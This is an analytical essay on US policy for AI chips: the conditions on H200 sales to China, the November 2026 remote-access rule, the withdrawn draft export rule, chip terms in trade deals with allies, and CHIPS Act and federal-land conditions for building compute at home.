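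BIS presents the volume limit as a security measure, saying that China's computing capabilities should not exceed those of the United States. The limit does affect that balance, but it applies regardless of who uses the chips in China. It is based on all US shipments of a chip since it first went on sale. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, Nvidia could send up to 300,000 to China. That ceiling would not fall when American customers moved to newer chips.

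Researchers disagree about whether the supply condition protects anyone. In CSIS's *Export Controls*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues that selling H200s to China does not reduce the supply of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, because the two use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory, and factories cannot simply switch between them. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* says that H200s and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity, so if supply is tight, chips for China would displace chips for the United States and its allies.

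Both could be right, because they compare the H200 with different chips. The supply condition would matter most while American customers still wanted many Blackwell chips, and less as they switched to Vera Rubin.

The revenue goal shaped the testing condition more clearly than any other security term. A laboratory in Taiwan could measure a chip's performance just as well, but the rule requires testing in the United States and keeps a presumption of denial for the same chips if an exporter sends them to China from anywhere else. According to a press report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it is "widely accepted" that the American review exists so that the government can collect its 25 percent. BIS also has a security reason to prefer American laboratories, because it can supervise them more easily. The revenue goal may have produced an extra check on the chips, even if officials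 wanted the check mainly because it brings the chips to the United States.

The test confirms how powerful the chips are but cannot show who will use them, so the rule relies largely on the Chinese buyer for that information. None of the nine certifications requires the buyer to admit American inspectors, though BIS says it will confirm them by "any methods it deems appropriate." Mayer Brown expected Congress to give BIS at least $10 million to enforce its restrictions on advanced AI chips, about what the duty would raise on $40 million of imports.

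The rules on where Chinese companies can put the chips also fit neither goal well. A Chinese company can seek H200s for a data center in Shanghai under case-by-case review, but officials presume denial if its data center is in Singapore. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* notes that BIS did not explain the difference. American officials could probably inspect a site in Singapore more easily than one in Shanghai. Revenue does not explain the difference either, because the same duty would apply to chips that went to Singapore through the United States.

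### Few chips, and a reluctant buyer

Beijing responded by limiting purchases. Howell reports that in January 2026 Chinese customs officials told their agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, and that the government told technology companies to halt orders. According to Mayer Brown, officials told companies at meetings not to buy the chips unless necessary. The government later let a few companies import some H200s, but used informal guidance to limit imports and steer buyers toward Chinese chips.

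Nvidia had licenses for limited quantities by then, but Howell says the company reportedly expected no meaningful shipments in the near term because of restrictions on both sides. The duty cannot have raised much money from so few sales.

Reinsch anticipated this problem in 2025, when he wrote that China was determined to develop its own technology and might already have decided that it did not want or need America's. If so, refusing to sell would not change China's plans, and selling freely would not make it dependent on American chips. Howell adds that the controls led China to pursue self-sufficiency faster.

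Beijing's reluctance also limits what we can learn about compliance from this case, because a buyer that wants few chips loses little if sales are suspended. If Nvidia passes any of the duty on to its Chinese customers, they lose even less.

Washington would also lose revenue if it ended the sales, at $2.5 billion for every $10 billion of chips by import value. That mattered little in early 2026, when little money was coming in. Howell notes that the duty helps security in one way, because its cost encourages Nvidia to serve American customers first.

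### How minerals entered the talks

The trade goal predates the revenue share. In December 2024 China retaliated for the Biden administration's expanded chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightening checks on graphite. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite. Manufacturers need such minerals for products from chips to military equipment.

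China, the buyer, used enforcement linkage. Its export controls helped push Washington to back down during the 2025 trade war, and Trump and Xi then agreed on a truce in South Korea. In November 2025 China suspended its mineral export ban for a year but kept a separate ban on exports to American military users. The United States approved sales of the H200 to China the following month.

The order of events does not prove that Washington traded the H200 for minerals. The suspension came first, and the US government had its own commercial reasons to allow the sale. But each side now had something the other wanted and could withdraw it. The truce also covered tariff relief and a pause on new Chinese controls on rare earths, another group of minerals. At a summit in May 2026, the two sides added a Chinese pledge to buy Boeing aircraft.

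Former US officials objected to the practice itself. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes their concern about negotiating security decisions in exchange for trade concessions or revenue. They pointed out that Washington had previously rejected Chinese attempts to negotiate on such terms. Once Washington has bargained over one control, Beijing has a reason to make threats or offers over the next, which it lacked while Washington firmly refused to negotiate.

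There is a case for bargaining, however, if China can cut off minerals that American weapons makers and chip companies need, because keeping that supply open is also a security goal. The Chinese pause would help American security more if it included military users, who remain under the ban.

### The November 2026 rule

The remote access rule tightened controls in the middle of the truce. Before November 2026, renting out computing power did not count as an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent one in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this exception to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. The note adds that the new rule narrows the exception without removing it.

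The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas data centers and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times.

The November rule requires a license when a data center will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12,000,000 TPP. The number of chips this allows without a license depends on the chip model. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the Nvidia B300 at 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. That figure already counts each multiplication and addition separately, so the TPP is 13,500 × 4, or 54,000.

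| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 333 |
| B300 | 54,000 | About 222 |

For comparison, in November 2025 the United States authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 chips of the B300's generation. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover most serious attempts to train a large model. Companies could still rent smaller amounts of compute at many sites, as long as the sites did not share work over a network. That would suit running finished models better than training new ones, because training usually requires the chips to work together.

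The rule has several softer features. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews these applications case by case and exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users of shopping sites and social media. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal, so operators may also face risks for past conduct.

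The second part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to the five diversion-risk countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. US-headquartered companies are exempt if exporters file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The license requirement makes it harder for a front company in Malaysia to buy chips and forward them.

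The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Putting the same people in charge of economic and security policy could make it easier to trade one for the other, but this rule tightened controls.

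### Did the truce hold back controls?

Commerce released the rule on November 16, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) also places the release before the meeting. This timing suggests that the truce did not prevent Washington from adopting major new chip controls.

Caution about the truce may still have delayed the rule on remote access to AI servers, though a complicated rule also takes time to draft. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said officials might share a draft rule with industry as soon as September. In November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was finishing the rule and that it could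 help answer the department's critics.

Domestic politics probably helped determine the date. The Republican Party had just lost the midterm elections. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. According to the Straits Times, the election result and the reports about Huang strengthened calls in Washington for tighter controls. These events may have made further delay politically harder, whatever the truce's earlier effect.

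China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. Yet on November 24 it extended the pause on mineral curbs, which was due to end three days later. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the new end date as January 27, 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on exports to US military users remained in force. Shortly after the extension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets.

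The extension is weaker evidence of Chinese tolerance than it first appears, because it lasts only two months, while the original pause lasted a year. Beijing will have to decide on minerals again about three weeks before February 17, the deadline for data centers that already serve Chinese companies to get licenses. By then it may know whether BIS is granting the licenses or refusing most of them.

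Zhou Mi, a researcher at the academy of China's Commerce Ministry, told reporters that China was showing patience while Washington decided what to do, and still had "many options." Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce, but retained a "re-escalation switch." This suggests that the truce may do more to limit how strictly Washington enforces controls than to keep it from adopting them. Washington could publish a strict rule for audiences at home and then approve many applications so that China keeps supplying minerals.

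Beijing also had reasons for restraint unrelated to the rule. Xi wanted stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027, and Trump was due to host him at a Group of 20 meeting in December. Trump had also pressed Nvidia to bring back Huang, a leading supporter of chip sales to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called Huang's return a "huge victory" for Beijing, but thought China had probably planned the extension before he returned.

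Beijing's reaction could affect later controls by changing how likely Washington thinks retaliation is. Suppose a new control brings Washington 5 units of benefit, and losing the minerals would do 8 units of harm. Washington holds back if it is certain that Beijing will retaliate, but goes ahead if it thinks the chance is below 5/8, about 63 percent. By keeping the pause in place, Beijing may have lowered Washington's estimate of that chance. The short extension has the opposite effect, because it keeps Washington aware that the next decision is close.

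The November rule therefore disproves the strongest claim, that the truce stopped Washington from tightening controls at all. It does not show whether the truce delayed the rule, softened it or will weaken its enforcement. The license decisions over the following months will be better evidence, especially if BIS approves large rentals that its description of the threat seems to rule out.

### Managed sales, or a control for sale?

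Not everyone who favors selling chips to China favors charging for the licenses. Supporters of the sales argue that AI leadership depends on making American technology the world standard, and that Nvidia can spend its earnings from China on better chips. Reinsch presents both this argument and the opposing one, that the chips strengthen a rival. He sees the disagreement as the latest round of a debate at least 40 years old over whether to "run faster or to trip the other guy."

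Reinsch calls the payment "a shakedown" and says it signals that American national security is "up for sale." He thinks letting companies buy the regulation they want opens the way to corruption and bad policy. Howell would let Nvidia sell H200s and opposes tighter limits, but he objects to using export controls to raise revenue, pursue industrial policy or gain leverage in trade talks. The Progressive Policy Institute takes no position on whether the chips are safe to sell and asks only that officials decide by objective security criteria.

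A reasonable defense of the payment is that taxing a safe sale does not harm security and gives the public part of the profit. The duty may also reduce the number of chips that reach China. But no charge makes an unsafe sale safe, and officials who expect revenue may be more willing to judge a doubtful chip safe. A licensing formula that counts investment toward a passing score would also encourage this.

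The performance limit in the January 2026 rule gives some support to that worry. BIS set it at a TPP of 21,000, just above the level of AMD's MI325X, and did not explain why chips below that number posed an acceptable risk. The government set the limit to fit existing products, the reverse of Reinsch's example, in which motorcycle makers designed their products to fit the government's limit. The Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink America's advantage in computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopted a more efficient number format. The volume limit and Beijing's restrictions make the lower figure unlikely, but BIS published no comparable estimate for the sales it would allow.

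Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Congress in January 2026 to reverse the policy and create lasting safeguards. A bill by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would require the administration to notify Congress 30 days before licensing such chips for China. Mast compared this to existing oversight of missile sales. The requirement would force officials to defend a sale in public before any revenue came in, though the revenue motive would remain.

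The November rule is weaker evidence against the charge than it might seem, because it closed a route that brought in little or no duty. Chips could travel from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. If Chinese companies lose access to rented chips, they also have more reason to ask Beijing for permission to buy H200s, on which Washington does collect duty. A tighter control could thus increase revenue, though nothing in the published rule suggests that this was its purpose.

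Trump's refusal to allow sales of the B30A is better evidence that the administration would not trade away some controls. Nvidia wanted to sell this newer chip, and allowing it could have brought in money and pleased Beijing. By contrast, the administration had treated the H200 as too dangerous to sell, with a presumption that licenses would be denied, then allowed sales in exchange for a payment without publishing a new risk assessment. Officials have not shown that they changed the decision for security reasons rather than for the money or the truce.

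## Chips for investment as a general rule: the 2026 draft and trade deals with allies

The Gulf and China deals each set terms for one buyer or one market. The US government has also tried twice to set terms for the whole world. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let foreign companies have more chips if they met security standards, but the government never enforced it. A Commerce Department draft reported in March 2026, which the government later withdrew, added investment in American data centers to the possible terms for the largest orders. Meanwhile, the Trump administration put chip and security terms into its trade deals with allies.

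### More chips for better security

The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy none. Most other countries were in the middle tier, where officials presumed approval until a country reached its allocation and then refused further licenses, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Tom's Hardware gives the limits in Nvidia H100s, which have about the same processing power as H200s.

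| Middle-tier buyer | Limit, in H100s | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Company with a small order | 1,700 | None; these chips did not count toward the country's limit |
| All unapproved companies in a country together | 50,000 | A license |
| The same companies, if their government reached an agreement with Washington | 100,000 | A license |
| Company approved to run data centers in a particular country | 320,000 | Strict security standards |

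A company that met the standards could therefore get more than six times as many chips as all its unapproved rivals in the country combined. It also no longer competed with them for the national allocation, because its chips didn't count against it. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists some of the standards, which covered ownership, staff, supply chains and AI-specific cybersecurity. Approved data centers also had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data.

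The caps had a security purpose of their own. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes them as an admission that officials could not police every data center and as an attempt to reduce the number of spare chips that might reach China. Middle-tier companies could get more chips by cutting their supply chain ties with China and meeting the standards. The larger quota gave buyers a reason to improve their safeguards without requiring anything else of them.

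Other parts of the rule also served American industry. Companies from the top tier could get permission to build beyond the caps in middle-tier countries, but Jenner & Block notes that they had to keep 75 percent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries. This would have kept most chips where diversion was less likely, and it would also have kept construction and jobs in rich allied countries. Alper and Nellis of Reuters report that the rule would have sent most purchases through a handful of American cloud companies. But the rule did not require any buyer to invest in American data centers.

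In April 2025, seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the rule, warning that it would push countries to buy cheap Chinese substitutes. Chinese suppliers had few chips to sell abroad that year, so the risk was mainly in later years. On May 13, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Removing the rule took another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, although officials were treating it as if it were not. The department argued that its announcement only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO concluded instead that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect.

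In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept an exception for companies that make chips and the worldwide reach of US controls over advanced chips made abroad. BIS removed the classification that controlled AI model weights. The rule had let companies store the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad only in data centers with strict protection against theft. That requirement ended before it was enforced, and nobody learned whether the promise of a larger quota would have persuaded companies to meet the security standards.

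### Steps by order size

Commerce sent its 129-page draft replacement to the White House budget office for review in late February 2026. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the draft also covered close allies. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Alper and Nellis, citing a document seen by Reuters, describe requirements that increased with the size of the order.

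| Size of installation | Reported terms |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | A possible license, with an exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that stops them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centers, or security guarantees |

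The draft's top step began at 200,000 chips. If the draft counted chips of the B300's generation, that number would have the processing power of about 680,000 H100s, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's limit for an approved company. Only a few buyers would want 200,000 such chips for one installation.

Several of the lower steps were strong security terms. A visit can show whether the chips are still in the building, and software that prevents clustering makes a small diverted shipment less useful for training a large model. However, Alper and Nellis found nothing in the document about protecting model weights.

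### Could investment replace a security guarantee?

The word "or" in the Reuters account matters. If a buyer could choose between investing and giving security guarantees, a rich buyer could invest to avoid a safeguard, much as an applicant can offset a low security score with a high investment score. If the draft required both, investment would only have made a license more expensive.

Press reports differ on whether the draft required investment or offered it as an alternative to security promises. Reuters, which had seen the document, used "or" in both its first report and its report on the withdrawal. Other outlets' summaries of Bloomberg's story said the largest buyers would give strict security promises and make matching investments. 3DTested, a technology site, described the investment as a requirement and did not mention an alternative.

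The requirements for smaller purchases make it unlikely that investment could have fully replaced security guarantees. A buyer of 90,000 chips would have needed assurances from its government, and a buyer of 190,000 might have had to admit inspectors as well. It would be strange to drop both requirements for a buyer of 250,000 chips because it had invested in the United States. The requirements probably accumulated, so investment could at most have replaced some further guarantee for the largest purchases. But no published report states this, and the government never released the text of the draft.

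Even this limited substitution would have been a weakness, because the largest installations can train the most capable models and extra safeguards matter most there. The drafters could have removed the ambiguity by requiring the guarantees from every buyer above 200,000 chips and using investment only to decide which qualified buyers to supply first.

### What matching investment would cost

3DTested wrote that the investment requirement would effectively make the chips twice as expensive. A buyer would need twice as much money if it had to match every dollar spent on chips with a dollar of investment, but the claim overstates the cost because the buyer would own something in return for the investment.

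A buyer of 200,000 chips at $40,000 each would spend $8 billion on chips. If chips make up 60 percent of a data center's cost, the whole site would cost about $13.3 billion. Matching only the chip spending with investment would raise the total to $21.3 billion. Matching the cost of the whole site, which is how the White House described the UAE's commitment, would raise it to $26.7 billion.

The cost of the investment to the buyer depends on what the money would have earned elsewhere. If the American data center returns 8 percent a year and the buyer could have made 10 percent on another investment of similar risk, an $8 billion investment costs it $160 million a year. Over five years that comes to $800 million, equivalent to a 10 percent tax on the chips. If the buyer had to match the cost of the whole site instead of just the chips, it would lose about $1.3 billion, or 17 percent of the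 chips' price. The chips would effectively cost twice as much only if the buyer lost its entire $8 billion investment.

The condition would bring in no extra money from a buyer that had already planned to invest in the United States. A sovereign wealth fund with billions already set aside for American technology could meet it easily, but a European cloud company might have to borrow the money or ask its government for it. Reuters describes the condition as one on foreign nations, and few governments would invest $8 billion abroad so that one private company could buy chips. A general rule like this would therefore have favored state-backed buyers such as those in the Gulf, however good or bad their security was.

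It would also have given buyers a reason to stay just below the threshold. In the example, buying the 200,000th chip adds $800 million in costs. A company could avoid this by building a smaller site, which might reduce the risk. It could also split the order among subsidiaries or neighboring countries, which would give inspectors more places to check.

### Why the draft failed

The department sent the draft for review on February 26, and the government's website showed it as withdrawn on March 13. Freifeld of Reuters noted that the posting gave no reason for the withdrawal. An unnamed US official quoted in Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* said the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft."

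The draft had gone further than that description suggests. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) reported that it was the sixth version and could not have left the Commerce Department without Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS had submitted it as a final rule.

Axios also reported the best evidence of why the draft was withdrawn. A senior White House official said it did not reflect President Trump's statements on export controls or the administration's policy of encouraging exports of American AI technology. Someone in the industry called the draft "diffusion 2.0." People who had seen it told Freifeld that it seemed quite burdensome, even though Commerce had condemned the Biden rule as burdensome. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement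 within the administration about how to achieve AI dominance while protecting national security.

None of these people singled out the investment condition. The White House seems to have objected to the number of sales that would need a license, so a draft with only security terms might have failed too. The administration also did not give up on exchanging chips for investment. A week before the withdrawal, Commerce said officials were discussing how to formalize the approach it had taken in the Gulf.

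Trump may also have preferred to keep bargaining one country at a time. According to Axios, he saw chip exports as leverage in talks with other governments and would likely want some control over how much access each one got. Under a published rule with fixed steps, every buyer would know what it had to do, and a buyer that had done it could object if Washington asked for more.

The draft's supporters could answer that it left officials plenty of discretion. According to *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits* (Eastland, 2026), BIS would have decided case by case, considering agreements between governments and the computing power each user wanted. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, saw this discretion as a problem. He told Reuters that the rule could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more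 secure, but that its worldwide license requirement raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security.

Khan's point helps explain why the added goal could have hurt the security terms even if it did not cause the draft to fail. Allies have good reason to accept inspections that protect chips from China, but less reason to cooperate if they suspect the inspections are meant to draw them into investment negotiations. BIS avoided some of this suspicion with its narrower rule of November 2026. The rule added license requirements for data centers anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted places, and for chips sent to five countries where BIS saw a risk of diversion. In the eight months between the draft and this rule, there was no general system of inspections for large installations abroad, though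 a simpler security rule might have taken just as long.

### The European Union: a promise with little to enforce it

Washington had already added chip terms to trade deals with allies. In a joint statement in August 2025, the United States and the European Union set a 15 percent ceiling on American tariffs for most European goods, and the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The EU also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to countries of concern. The United States would try to make chip exports easier once those requirements were in place.

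In principle this is a good sequence, because the security requirements come before the easier exports. The trade talks also produced a written security commitment that the EU had not given before. But the statement set no deadline for the commitment and no penalty for failing to meet it. Private companies buy most of the chips used in Europe, and a statement of intent from the EU does not oblige them to order any.

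The greater weakness was that Washington had little left to withhold. The Diffusion Rule had put only ten of the EU's 27 members in the top tier, so countries such as Poland and Portugal had something to gain from an agreement on security. After May 2025 Washington did not enforce the caps on these countries, and most European buyers could get chips without a license. The March draft would have restored Washington's leverage by requiring licenses for allies, but it lasted only two weeks in review. The November 2026 rule added no EU country to the list of diversion risks.

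In January 2026 the European Parliament suspended work on the EU's promised tariff cuts after Trump threatened new tariffs in a dispute over Greenland. The suspension delayed the trade half of the wider deal and gave European officials another reason to put off new security rules that Washington wanted. It did not stop chip sales, since these never depended on the tariff cuts.

### The United Kingdom: a trade dispute reaches technology

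The British case shows more directly how a trade dispute can delay technical cooperation. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a nonbinding memorandum covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. It called for their government institutes for testing advanced AI to work more closely together. American companies announced large data center investments in Britain around the same time.

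The memorandum's operation depended on progress with a broader trade deal from May 2025. In December, newspapers reported that the US government had suspended the technology deal because it was unhappy with the trade talks. American complaints included Britain's tax on the revenue of large digital companies and its food safety rules. British officials said talks were continuing.

This was enforcement linkage, with technology as the penalty and trade concessions as the aim. The penalty was mild for chip buyers. Britain was in the Diffusion Rule's top tier, and BIS did not list it as a diversion risk in November 2026, so companies could keep building with American chips. But the suspension put at risk joint work on AI testing and standards, which both governments had wanted for its own sake and which is unrelated to British poultry inspection.

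The United States also loses when two testing institutes share less information, and it loses more if a model turns out to be dangerous. Washington may have thought this way of applying pressure would do it little harm. A government that wants to press for trade concessions would do less harm by withholding a tariff cut. The two institutes had been cooperating under a separate agreement since 2024, so some of their work did not depend on the new deal.

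### Malaysia: alignment, then a license requirement

Malaysia gave the firmest security commitment of the three and had the most to lose. It has a fast-growing data center industry, and American officials had long suspected companies there of forwarding chips to China. On July 14, 2025, while negotiating over a threatened 25 percent tariff, Malaysia began to require permits for the export and transshipment of advanced American AI chips. The United States set the tariff at 19 percent a few weeks later. In October the two countries signed a trade agreement in which Malaysia promised to align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them.

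The timing fits the claim that trade benefits can win security commitments. But ten days before the permit rule, the press had reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand, so Malaysia could have acted to protect its chip supply even without a tariff at stake. The October promise is better evidence for the effect of trade because it appeared in the same document as the tariff terms.

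The tariff half weakened in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used for such tariffs did not authorize them. Malaysia had accepted obligations partly to get relief from a tariff that the president had no power to impose under that law. In the repeated-game models, a promise backed by another bargain becomes less secure when that bargain loses its value. Washington could threaten tariffs under other laws, but their procedures and limits make it harder to do so quickly.

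In November 2026 BIS listed Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as countries that need licenses because of diversion risk. Malaysia's promise had not persuaded American officials that chips were safe there, either because enforcement had fallen short or because officials had never expected much from it. The new requirement does not prove that Malaysia broke its word, since BIS treated the other four countries the same way.

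The decision also affects what other governments can expect. Malaysia tightened its own controls and signed an agreement, and 13 months later it faced stricter American terms. If BIS now eases licensing for Malaysian sites that pass inspections, Malaysia will still have gained something from its original commitment. If BIS treats Malaysia no better than countries that promised nothing, the next trading partner will have less reason to offer export controls in negotiations.

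### Selling the whole package

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, offers foreign buyers help instead of asking them for money. Groups of American companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and the government can support the packages it selects with financing and diplomacy. The companies still have to comply with export controls.

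Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes an American strategy with two tracks: tighter reviews of chip exports, and packages of American technology and security standards. It reports that the Commerce Department invited proposals on March 16, 2026, three days after withdrawing the draft rule. By then, the first track no longer had a general rule in draft, and only the second was progressing.

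The program's added goal, market share for American companies, could support security better than an investment pledge does. American regulators can more easily watch a foreign buyer that gets its chips, cloud service and security system from American suppliers. The buyer also depends on those suppliers for updates and repairs, which gives it a continuing reason to follow the rules. A one-time investment in Texas doesn't make the buyer easier to watch or give it that continuing reason to comply.

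The risk is that a department will not want to refuse an export license, or later suspend the buyer, after promoting the package abroad and helping to finance it. The executive order leaves the license requirements in place, so the safeguard depends on whether BIS can turn down a package that the rest of the department wants to sell. The first refusal, or the first license requiring inspections that the companies had not proposed, would be good evidence that it can.

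## Energy, labor and industrial conditions on building compute at home

A government that wants compute built at home can attach conditions to subsidies, public land, permits and grid connections, but it has no export license to withhold from the builder. The security risks also change. Chips in a Virginia data center can be misused without being smuggled out, because a foreign customer can rent them and a thief can copy the models they run.

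### The terms of the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for chip factories in the United States. The act's main security term bars a company that accepts an award from materially expanding its advanced chip production in China or another country of concern for ten years. A 2023 Commerce rule set the limit at a 5 percent increase in a factory's capacity, or 10 percent for older kinds of chips, and let the department take back the whole award after a breach.

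The added goals came partly from Congress, which required builders to pay construction workers the local prevailing wage, and partly from Commerce. In its February 2023 invitation to apply, the department told companies to assess local labor needs and explain how they would recruit, train and keep workers, according to Route Fifty's *Feds to Hand Out $39B to Chip Makers in Workforce Development Subsidies* (2023). Companies that wanted more than $150 million also needed a plan for affordable child care, and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the plan had to cover construction workers as well as factory staff. Companies that received more than $150 million had to share part of any unexpectedly high profits with the government. The CHRO Association, a group for personnel executives, says Commerce also encouraged project labor agreements, which set union terms for a whole construction site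 before work begins.

The White House (2023) argued that child care would strengthen national security. That is true only if child care attracts workers who would otherwise stay away, the factory is short of such workers, and its output reduces American dependence on foreign chips. Each of these conditions could be met, but meeting them would not stop a recipient from expanding in China.

### Did the added goals delay the factories?

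In April 2023 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein used the CHIPS invitation as an example of what he called "everything-bagel liberalism." His other main example was affordable housing in San Francisco, where public money comes with rules that make building slower and more expensive. Klein complained that officials can defend each added goal separately but rarely ask what all of them cost together. Chips already cost more to make in the United States than in Asia, and each new requirement used up some of the subsidy meant to close that gap.

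Defenders of the child care requirement replied that chip factories cannot run without workers. EdSurge's *Microchip Companies Create Child Care Programs to Win Federal Funds* (2024) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo calling child care "not a social issue" but an economic one. The direct cost was probably small. Spending $20 million a year on child care for ten years would total $200 million, about 3 percent of the $6.1 billion that Micron was due to receive. But money alone may not solve the problem. The Century Foundation, a think tank that supports the requirement, points out that child care is scarce in some places where companies plan factories.

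Klein's argument is stronger on timing. President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, and the Commerce Department announced its first preliminary award 16 months later. EdSurge counted only seven winners by May 2024. The first final award came in September 2024, and TSMC and Intel signed theirs that November, 27 months after the act became law.

These dates do not show what the two sides were negotiating. Commerce had to set up a new office, examine the companies' finances and agree on milestones for each payment. Federal money could also trigger an environmental review, and in October 2024 Congress exempted many chip projects from that review. Congress did not change the child care terms, which suggests it saw environmental review as the greater threat to the schedule.

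Construction delays also appear to have had mainly other causes. TSMC broke ground in Arizona in April 2021, almost two years before Commerce published its terms. In July 2023 it postponed production from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers to install equipment, though production then began in late 2024. TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about a year less from groundbreaking to production, but it makes less advanced chips. Intel postponed its first Ohio factory to 2030 or 2031 to match its spending to demand. Micron broke ground in New York in January 2026, after waiting for environmental reviews.

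Klein's critics can therefore say that the best-known delays had other causes. But TSMC's explanation only partly supports Raimondo, because the company lacked workers who could install specialized machines, and child care does little to train people for that work.

### Intel and the government's stake

Reuters reported in February 2025 that the second Trump administration wanted to renegotiate some awards and objected to terms such as child care. The administration was also frustrated that some recipients had announced expansions abroad, including in China. Intel had announced a $300 million investment in its packaging and testing plant in Chengdu after winning its preliminary award. The act allows some investment of this kind, so the security term was narrower than its critics wanted.

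In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. It paid $8.9 billion, using $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips. Intel said the deal also ended the profit-sharing and repayment provisions on $2.2 billion it had already received. According to Reuters, the amended agreement dropped earlier project milestones but kept limits on expansion in certain countries.

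The main security term therefore outlasted several of the added goals. Enforcing that term could be harder, though, because the government now owns part of the company it would have to punish. The direct loss would be modest, at about $100 million on the government's shares if a penalty reduced Intel's value by $1 billion. The political damage could be larger, since officials who present the stake as a success will not want to cause a fall in the share price.

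### Two orders for federal land

On January 14, 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden issued an order that combined security, energy and labor terms for data centers on federal land. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each and lease them to AI developers. Developers had to protect the sites against physical attacks and hacking, and help the government assess the security risks of models trained there. They also had to bring enough new clean power to supply the data center, pay the full cost of the infrastructure, meet high labor standards and buy an appropriate share of American-made chips. The target for full operation was the end of 2027.

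President Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, with an order to speed up permits. The new order covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI, and the power plants and lines that supply them. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, or if officials select it for other reasons, such as national security. The order favors gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power and offers lighter environmental review, financial support and access to federal land.

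| Term | January 2025 order | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protection of the site and assessment of models | National security is one way to qualify, with no standard for protecting models |
| Energy | New clean power to match demand | Support for power sources that can run at any time |
| Labor | High labor standards | None |
| Main benefit to the builder | A lease on federal land | Faster permits, possible financial support and federal land |

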